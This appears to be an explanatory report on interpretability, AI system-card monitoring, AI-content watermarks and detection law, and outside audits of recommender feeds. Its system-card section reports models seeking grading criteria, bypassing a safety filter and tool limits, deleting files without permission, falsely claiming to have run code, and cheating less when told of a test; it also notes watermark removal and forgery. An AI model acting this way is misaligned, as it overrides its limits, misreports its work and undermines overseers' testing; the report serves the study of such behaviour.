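Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers believed that neurons were unreadable, and several results from 2026 challenge that belief. A neuron calculates one number from its layer's input and adds that number times a fixed vector to the model's running state. The rotation argument that applied to the film recommender doesn't apply to neurons, because each neuron passes its number through a curved function separately from the others, and mixing neurons together would change the model's output. Individual neurons could therefore correspond to concepts, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

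*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that individual neurons mostly do represent single concepts. Cammarata helped establish the opposite view. In one image model, a famous neuron fired for both cat faces and car fronts, and in 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the same model that seemed to hide a car feature among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, since no later part of the network uses the supposedly hidden combination. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% are after ordinary improvements to its architecture, with no change in size or training data.

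The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. On this account, much of what looks like a random mixture is a concept that grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

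These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages, which could be counted as one topic or several. The jump from a median score of 0 in 2023 to 90% in 2026 therefore partly reflects a change in how researchers count, as well as better tools and different models.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper also from Goodfire, offers tests that depend less on such judgements. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the "experts" of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, parts of the network that the model uses only when needed. The model's loss at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and a second model used the description to guess whether the neuron would fire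 on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy test because random text rarely resembles what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and put back activity simulated from its description, which repaired only 73% of the repairable damage.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to seemingly unrelated questions about the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In both cases it promotes the word "John". Across their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many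 neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

The most direct challenge so far concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token, because it has so many more in total. Each neuron may well be readable, but a person tracing an answer in a large model would have to read far more of them.

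testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the neurons of their best models are equally clean, but expects at least some of the work to carry over to those models. If it does, outsiders would benefit most, since reading neurons doesn't require training an autoencoder first.

The choice of unit also matters less if the goal is to catch bad behaviour rather than to understand the whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders were also worse at spotting harmful requests than simple classifiers trained on activations. Its interpretability team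 has since given up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to more practical problems, as Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

### What system cards report

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. One reason, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning, which was never fully faithful, may catch less. The company's system cards describe what its researchers have found by looking inside the models.

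Anthropic used autoencoder features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, whose card appeared in April 2026. The researchers listed worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tests, and found features that matched them. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in about 99% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded false alarms, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

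In one flagged episode, the model searched the computer's files for the criteria used to grade its work, and found them. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" raised the alarm. In another, the model couldn't complete a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it opened the list of applications and ran system commands from there. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the alarm revealed, but never used the features directly as a training signal. That was sensible, because a model trained not to trigger an alarm might learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it, as happened when OpenAI penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning.

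Some of the labels were misleading. When a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, the model planned a way around it. Features labeled as secrecy and policy violations became active, which suggested deliberate wrongdoing. But another tool, which translates activations into English, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The translation tool can be wrong too. Anthropic warns that it can invent details, and trusts it mainly when the same concept appears repeatedly.

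The researchers also tested whether certain activations affected the model's destructive behavior. They took real transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, cut them off just before the act, and let the model continue with certain activations turned up. Adding activity associated with calm or relaxation made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Adding frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Few people would have guessed this from the labels, which shows why testing an activation's effects is more informative than relying on a plausible label. This work used early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final one behaves this way much less often.

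Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on a newer translation tool, the natural language autoencoder. A Claude-based investigator used it to look for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations represented. In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The tool's description of the activations at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In another conversation, the model gave good emotional support to a simulated user, but the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a graded exercise.

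The claim about the game was false regardless of the readout, and anyone could have found that out by checking which tools the model had. The readout adds some evidence that the falsehood wasn't an innocent mistake. It's harder to say how common such cases are, because most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. The company describes kinds of behaviour and individual examples but doesn't estimate how often the readout misses something, so a clean readout would be weak evidence that a model isn't concealing anything.

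The clearest numbers concern awareness of being tested. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of behavioural tests, and a second model score them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the shares with such a score:

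| Model | Share of transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

*Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, says that model privately considered whether it was being tested about 29% of the time, which is a different measure. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes behaviour. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the tests make them look safer than they are.

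An outsider, peralice (2026), found some evidence of this effect without looking inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, sometimes adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and being told about a test isn't the same as suspecting one. But it measures the change in behaviour, which the internal scores don't, and anyone who can pay for access to the models can repeat it.

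### Who can use these tools

Outsiders can read a model's activations only if they have its weights or a company is willing to run the analysis for them. Chatbots and paid APIs return text, and sometimes a few probabilities, but no activations. So nobody outside Anthropic can check the readouts in its system cards without the company's help. Outsiders could apply a sparse autoencoder to the miniature version of the Phoenix recommender that X released, but not to the full model.

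With an open model, the main constraint is computing power. A model with 35 billion parameters, like the one Tigges and colleagues studied, takes up about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which just fits on one large data-centre chip. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 terabytes and dozens of such chips. Small models run on a good home computer, and some can be studied without one on the public website Neuronpedia. There, anyone can look up the features of several open models, see the texts that activate them and generate a circuit graph for their own prompt. Goodfire has published a similar atlas of neurons.

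Outsiders have made discoveries with these tools. Pranav Viswanath, who doesn't work for Anthropic, applied the company's natural language autoencoders to Llama-70B, an open model. Viswanath inserted concepts into the model's activations and found that some affected the model even when its answers denied noticing anything. This is another reason not to rely on a chatbot's statements about itself.

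Ordinary users gain little from any of this so far. The most promising use seems to be a feed that could offer named features as controls, which would act on the recommender's own numbers instead of on a separate list of interests. Showing people an English readout of a chatbot's activations would be riskier, because the readout can contain invented details and people often fail to notice when an explanation is wrong.

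Regulators could make better use of interpretability tools if they have access to the model and a specific question. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded, using autoencoder features among other methods. The fourth could only chat with the model and failed. A regulator could test a company's own tools in a similar way, by having an independent group plant hidden behaviours in copies of a model and counting how many the company finds. The result would be a miss rate, which is missing from system cards, at least for behaviours similar to the planted ones.

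## How can people tell which content was made by AI?

Someone who finds an essay, picture or video online usually has only the item itself, which isn't enough to tell whether AI made it, or which system did. Source links, published code and interpretability don't help here because they all require a known system. Developers can hide a signal in what their models generate, cameras and software can attach signed records to files, and detectors can look for traits typical of AI. Each method misses a lot, and researchers and legislators disagree about who should be responsible for making them work.

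### A detector as a condition of release

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* that the law require developers to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting a generative model's output before they release the model to the public. Anyone would be able to use the tool free of charge after the release. The twelve researchers include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists to warn about risks from AI.

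Knott and colleagues argue that readers need to know whether AI made something because they have to assess AI and human work differently, though human work isn't always better. A teacher who knows that AI wrote an essay will ask whether the student learned anything, and a patient who knows that AI drafted a doctor's advice will ask how carefully the doctor checked it. They compare the rule to food labelling, where particular needs justify particular rules even though shoppers have no general right to know everything about a product.

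They argue that requiring people to label their posts isn't enough, because some won't do it. They also expect AI content to become so similar to human content that detectors can't tell them apart unless developers build their generators to support detection. Their case for putting the duty on developers depends on this prediction, which is their most doubtful premise because some detectors have done well without developers' help.

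Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, then asked who should use reliable detectors once they exist. They expect schools and many businesses to adopt them voluntarily to protect their reputations. They think social media companies have less incentive, so the law should require those companies to check every post and label AI-generated ones. The companies would also give a lower ranking to accounts that post AI-generated content in bulk for advertising money, and let users hide all AI-generated content. Newspapers and broadcasters would check everything they publish, and search engines would leave out sites full of unlabelled AI content. When detection isn't working well, companies would have to tell users that unlabelled items may still be AI-generated.

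Open-weight models are the hardest case for the proposal because people who run a downloaded model can remove the code that marks its output. Knott and colleagues reply that most open models are modified versions of a few core ones, so marks and licence terms in the core models would carry over to many others, but they accept that state-backed groups will ignore the rule. In 2024 they went further and recommended that regulators stop developers from releasing the weights of the most capable models. That would give up a lot for better detection, since it would also end the outside research that open weights make possible. A ban in one country also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

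Detectors will also wrongly flag some human writing as AI-made. A student who wrote an essay without AI may have no way to prove it. Knott and colleagues consider this error especially harmful and want developers to concentrate on reducing it, and to check whether it affects some groups more than others. For any given detector, though, raising the threshold for flagging text also lets more AI text through.

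It is not obvious how to label text that people and AI write together. The 2023 proposal would treat a document as human if AI suggestions are sparse and as AI-generated if they are dense, but it sets no threshold between the two. The 2024 paper points out that the company knows the user's prompts and could leave out the mark when the user did much of the work. The company would then decide what counts as someone's own writing.

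Knott and colleagues also suggest that restricting AI-generated posts may raise fewer free-speech problems, because the person who posts the text didn't express it. This argument seems weak, because someone who shares a cartoon they didn't draw is still expressing an opinion.

Some advocates of AI detection want the law to require a reliable detector without specifying a method, and they think logging deserves more attention. With logging, the company running a model keeps a private copy of everything it generates, and the detector searches those copies as plagiarism software searches published essays. In a 2023 test by Krishna and colleagues, logging detected reworded text better than watermarking did. But the company would have to keep text that users may want it to delete, and it couldn't log anything from a model running on someone else's computer.

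Readers would also need one tool that queries every company's detector, since they don't know which model might have produced a text. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their mistakes are independent, the combined tool will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, of human texts. Because these errors add up, each detector would have to be far more accurate than if it were used alone.

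### Watermarks in text

A text watermark works by slightly biasing the model's choice of words. In the best-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green list" and a "red list". It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The lists change at every step, so readers shouldn't notice a pattern. A detector with the key can recreate the lists and count how many tokens are green. It then calculates

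z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens checked, g is the number that are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Text by someone who doesn't know the lists should contain about γT green tokens. The top of the fraction is the excess over that number, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. So z is how many standard deviations the green count is above the number expected by chance.

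Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector finds 130 green tokens. Chance would give about 100, so the excess is 30. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

The result depends heavily on length and on how much of the text the model wrote:

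| Text | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens from the model | 130 | 4.2 |
| 40 tokens from the model | 26 | 1.9 |
| 200 tokens from the model and 200 from a person | 230 | 3.0 |

The short text has the same proportion of green tokens as the first, but 3 or 4 in 100 human texts of that length score as high. In the last row, only half of the person's tokens are green, which weakens the signal. Even the strong result in the first row isn't reliable when many texts are checked. A service that checked 10 million human texts a day and flagged every score of 4.2 or more would wrongly flag over 100 a day.

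Some text can't carry a watermark because the model has no choice of words. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model has to write "Canberra" whether or not it's one of the "green" words that the watermark makes more likely. Computer code and quotations are hard to watermark for the same reason.

### How SynthID differs

Google's SynthID is a family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the text version in *Nature* in 2024. This version draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament, rather than directly raising the probability of a list of tokens. In each round, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate a random 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher number wins, and the software breaks ties at random.

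Take a single round in which the model gives restaurant A a probability of 0.6 and restaurant B a probability of 0.4. The software draws two candidates, which may both be the same restaurant. The four possible pairs of random numbers are equally likely:

| A's number | B's number | Chance of choosing A | Chance that the chosen name has a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
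| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the second row, for example, A loses only if both candidates are B, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Averaged over the random numbers, A still wins 60% of the time, so the watermark doesn't favour either restaurant. But in 62% of cases the chosen name has a 1, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A detector with the key averages the random numbers over the whole text and over many rounds, 30 in the version Google published. The green-list method doesn't guarantee that the average probabilities stay the same, and a strong push towards green tokens can lead to odd wording.

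Google tested its SynthID watermark on almost 20 million live answers from its chatbot Gemini and found no meaningful difference in how users rated marked and unmarked ones. That is good evidence that the watermark doesn't spoil the text, but the test didn't measure how well it survives editing. SynthID also works only on passages that are long enough and allow enough choice of words.

Image watermarks have more room, because software can spread the signal over millions of pixels. They can usually withstand ordinary compression and cropping, but deliberate attacks can remove them. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the winning team removed about 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. Text watermarks also weaken when someone rewrites the passage. Researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes forge a text watermark, which would make a person's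 writing look like a particular company's output. Watermarks are therefore most useful for finding AI content that nobody has tried to disguise. That may well be most AI content, but it leaves out much of what worries legislators.

Watermarks also leave outsiders dependent on the company. Only those who hold the key can run the test, and publishing the key makes the mark easier to remove and forge. A public website that checks uploads without revealing the key is a reasonable compromise, but users have to trust its answers.

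### Signed records

Provenance tools record where a file came from, whether or not AI was involved. Most of them follow C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A C2PA record is metadata, information stored with a file rather than in the picture itself.

When a camera takes a photo or an AI model generates an image, the software records statements such as the name of the device or model and the time. It also calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. It then signs the statements and the hash with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. If someone crops the picture in compatible software, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature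 is valid, the picture has not changed since it was signed.

The signature doesn't show that the statements are true. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found that it would sign a picture it hadn't taken. Even a camera that works properly can photograph a staged scene or a screen. Readers therefore have to decide whether to trust the signer, much as they decide whether to trust a newspaper.

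Records easily get lost on the way to a reader. Social media platforms resize and compress uploads, which changes the file so the old hash no longer matches. Many also strip metadata to save space or to protect users, since it can include the location where someone took a photo. To preserve the record, a platform has to check it before processing the file and then sign a new record. A screenshot is a new file with no record. The standard allows a watermark that points to a copy of the record in a database, but the platform still has to look for the watermark.

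In October 2025, The Washington Post tested eight large platforms by uploading an AI-generated video with a C2PA record. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to open the description to see it. The failure resulted mostly from the platforms' choices, because the file contained the information when they received it.

Knott and colleagues see signed records and AI detectors as complements. Once enough honest sources sign their work, people can treat unsigned material with more caution. That is a long way off, since most real photos have no signed record. People who need anonymity, such as dissidents, would also need a way to prove that a person made a recording without revealing which person.

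### Detectors without a mark

Commercial detectors have to judge unmarked text by its style. Some use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, and others are trained on large collections of human and AI writing. The likelihood that flagged text came from AI depends on the detector's error rates and on how much of the text it checks is AI-generated.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. A school runs it on 10,000 essays:

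| Share of essays by AI | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Chance that a flagged essay is by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The detector is the same in every row. When cheating is rare, most of the students it flags are innocent, because there are so many more human-written essays to misclassify. A teacher can't tell from an advertised "98% accuracy on human writing" alone how likely it is that a flagged student cheated.

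Early detectors were much worse than this one. OpenAI's own classifier caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it in July 2023. If a tenth of the texts had been by AI, only about a quarter of the texts it flagged would have been AI text. The same year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren. Knott and colleagues warn about this kind of bias.

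Some detectors have improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best commercial product they tested made almost no errors on medium and long passages. This is evidence against the 2023 prediction that unassisted detection would quickly fail as models improved. Knott and colleagues had already softened that prediction in 2024, when they wrote that reliable detectors would emerge "from time to time" without developers' support. But a detector trained on today's models may do worse on the next ones, and short posts give it little text to judge. If a detector flags a student's essay, the teacher has reason to ask the student about it but doesn't have enough evidence to impose a penalty.

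### What the law requires

The EU and California have both written part of the 2023 proposal into law, though neither makes a proven detector a condition of release.

| | AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Free public checking tool | Not in the article itself | Required |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some published text | Developers no longer have to offer them |
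| Start of the marking duty | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026, with a new text since 30 September |

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires developers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost. The duty doesn't cover systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. Article 50(4) separately requires those who use the systems to visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Knott and colleagues object to that exception because a reviewer with a lot of AI text to check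 may hardly read it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but changed little in Article 50, although many people thought it had postponed the whole article. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *You talkin to me*, a guide by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, explains that the Omnibus gave extra time only for the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August. That extension ended on 2 December 2026. Systems released since August had to comply at once, and so did anyone publishing deepfakes. Nobody has to go back and label content from before August.

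A voluntary code of practice gives the practical details. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), less than two months before the duties began. A first draft, from December 2025, called for developers to combine several kinds of mark because no single one was reliable enough. Companies may comply in other ways, but in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance with Article 50. The code matters more than its voluntary status suggests because the article doesn't define "robust" or "reliable".

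California legislators passed the state's AI transparency law in 2024 and later moved its start from January to August 2026. They then rewrote it with SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and applied immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, and now covers almost any generative system open to the public in California. Systems designed mainly to assist people with disabilities are exempt until 2029.

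The text of SB 1000 in CalMatters' legislative database (2026) requires a hidden disclosure that gives the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the item. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Cropping, resizing and colour changes don't count as alterations. Developers must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosures, or direct users to someone else's.

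SB 1000 renames the old law's "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the tool checks for a particular company's mark. If it finds no mark, the image may still come from another company's model or have lost its mark. SB 1000 also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label, so someone who doesn't think to check an image will depend on the platform that shows it.

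Platforms' duties start on 1 January 2027, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to look for standard provenance data and let users inspect it. CalMatters' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring platforms to show such data "instead of removing it". That requirement addresses the failure the Washington Post found. Duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices start in 2028.

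### Labels in practice

Platforms already label some AI content by reading marks, running their own detectors and asking users to declare it. In its 2026 risk report under the DSA, TikTok said it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that it's unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. Without the total number of AI-generated videos, readers can't tell whether TikTok labelled nearly all of them or a small fraction. The figure also doesn't show how many of the labels were wrong.

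Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms in 2025. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. The test provides little information about any one platform's overall rate, but because Indicator knew that every post was AI-generated, it could measure the share that platforms missed, which TikTok's count of millions leaves out.

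In 2024, Meta put a "Made with AI" label on Facebook and Instagram pictures whose metadata recorded the use of an AI tool. Photographers complained that it was labelling real photos after minor retouching, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is less likely to be false, but it is less informative, because it can apply to anything from a photo with a speck of dust removed to a picture of an invented scene.

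The wording of AI labels matters because even a label that is correct about AI's involvement can make people doubt a true story. In experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that headlines labelled as AI-generated seemed less accurate and that people were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article, and the effect disappeared when the researchers told them that AI had played a smaller part.

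Labels seem to have less effect on how persuasive a text is. Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They labeled the arguments as written by AI for some participants, as written by a human expert for others, and not at all for the rest. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the arguments changed opinions by about the same amount in every group. This is consistent with the result for headlines, because readers can judge an argument on its merits but depend largely on trust in the writer to judge whether a headline is accurate.

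Labelling only some items may also make the rest look more trustworthy. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when fact-check warnings appeared on some false headlines, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. They studied warnings about falsehood, not AI labels, but if AI labels have the same effect, a platform that labels 30% of AI content could make the other 70% more convincing.

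## What can outsiders find out without the company's help?

Indicator uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to measure how often platforms fail to label them. Outsiders can study feeds and chatbots in a similar way, by controlling what goes in and recording what comes out. They can run automated test accounts, collect data that users donate, reorder real feeds with a browser extension, or ask a chatbot the same questions many times. None of this requires the company's permission, though companies have tried to stop some of it.

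### Measuring amplification

Many outside studies ask whether a feed favours some kind of content, such as posts from one political side. Wisniak and Belli (2024), in *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms*, describe amplification as the extra exposure that a recommender gives to a piece of content, and note that nobody has agreed on a definition. A simple measure is

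amplification = share of the ranked feed / share of a comparison feed

If posts about football make up 30% of a user's ranked feed and 20% of the comparison feed, their amplification is 30 / 20 = 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that ranking doesn't change their share, and a value below 1 would mean that ranking reduces it.

The usual comparison is a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows. For Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, volunteers recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds on X in 2023. The average shares imply these values:

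| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |

The amplification of conservative posts is smaller when they are measured as a share of political posts only, because X was showing people more politics in general. That share rose from 31.3% to 34.2%, an amplification of 1.09. It rose more for Democrats, from 5.4% to 9.3% (an amplification of 1.7), than for Republicans and independents, from 52.4% to 54.2% (1.03).

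A different comparison feed can reverse the answer. If football makes up 40% of all posts on the platform, the football fan's ranked feed has an amplification of 30 / 40 = 0.75 relative to a random sample of posts. The ranked feed shows more football than the accounts the user chose to follow would, but less than the random sample would, so someone with a complaint about the platform can pick whichever comparison supports it.

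The ranked feed influences whom people follow, so a chronological feed isn't neutral either. Gauthier and colleagues switched some users from the chronological feed to the ranked one. The share of posts by conservative accounts in those users' chronological feeds was later 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of users who weren't switched, or roughly 24% instead of 15%. If 24% of the posts in a ranked feed are by conservative accounts, their amplification is 1.6 when measured against the 15% feed, but 1.0 against the 24% one. So the more a recommender has already changed whom people follow, the less amplification this method will detect.

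### Test accounts

Researchers can use software to run test accounts, called "sock puppets", so that they know everything each account has done. They train the accounts on chosen content and then record what the platform recommends. With enough accounts to average out chance, they can attribute differences between feeds to the training. Mousavi and colleagues used such accounts to identify false explanations from TikTok, and Kaplan and colleagues used them to test TikTok's buttons.

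In a larger study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) looked for political bias on TikTok before the election. They created 21 accounts every week for 27 weeks and used false locations to place them in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each week, nine accounts watched up to 400 Democratic-aligned videos, nine watched up to 400 Republican-aligned ones, and three watched none. The accounts then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended, with an hour's break after every ten videos to avoid looking automated. The researchers used the votes of three language models to decide whether each video was political and which side it took.

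The Republican accounts received about 12% more videos that matched their side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 8% more videos from the opposing side. Most of the difference came from videos attacking a party, and the difference remained when the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers. In the version in *Nature*, TikTok also favoured Republican content more than any of 48 simulated recommenders driven by engagement, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Audit Finds TikTok Pushed More Republican Content in 2024 U.S. Race*.

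This is good evidence that TikTok treated the two groups differently, but it doesn't establish why. Public counts of likes and shares don't include how long people watch, which clearly affects TikTok's feed. The biggest Democratic channels belonged mostly to politicians, talk shows and news outlets, while more of the biggest Republican ones belonged to independent influencers, so TikTok may have been responding to the formats the accounts watched as well as the politics. The researchers could classify only videos with transcripts, about 23% of the total, though they found a similar partisan mix in a sample of the rest. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* also mentions the same team's earlier audit of YouTube, which found a tilt to the left, so the method doesn't always find one to the right.

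Hardly anyone watches 400 partisan videos in a day, so the 12% isn't an estimate of what American voters saw. Test accounts also can't show how feeds affect people, because no person is watching them. Even recording the feed can change it, since TikTok plays videos automatically and counts them as watched. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), which used 25 test accounts, avoided this by requesting the list of recommended videos from TikTok's servers and ending the session before any could play.

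Platforms also look for automated accounts and shut them down. Ibrahim and colleagues could use only 323 of the 567 runs they started, partly because TikTok had detected some of the accounts. They had planned to continue until the inauguration in January 2025, but had to end the project early because TikTok's detection improved after 11 November.

### Data donated by users

Outsiders can study data donated by real people. Volunteers have installed an extension that records their feed for Mozilla and shared their chatbot conversations with Amani and colleagues. People in the EU can also ask a company for a copy of their personal data and give it to researchers.

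Such data can show what people saw, but not why they saw it. A feed may be full of conservative posts simply because the user likes them. Recording two feeds for the same person, as the volunteers on X did, removes much of this problem.

Correcting for who volunteers is harder. Gauthier and colleagues offered extra pay for running their extension, but only 784 of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey ran it. The extension also worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer. Donated feeds and conversations can also contain posts and messages by other people, who haven't agreed to take part.

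### Experiments on real feeds

To find out whether a feed changes people's opinions, researchers have to assign feeds at random. They could do this on X without the company's help because users could choose between the chronological and ranked feeds. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid people to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished.

About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Among these, 25.2% of those who moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who moved were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% compared with 33.4%). Across all questions about policy and current events, opinions shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, about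 an eighth of the typical spread between people. The ranked feed had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other one.

Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts they found through the ranked feed, so turning it off doesn't undo its effect. If so, earlier experiments that only switched ranking off, including a large one run with Meta's cooperation, could have missed a real influence.

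Another possible explanation is that people who deliberately chose the chronological feed react differently to a ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned who switched feeds, but not who started on the chronological feed. The result held when they adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Also, only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and X has replaced its ranking model since 2023.

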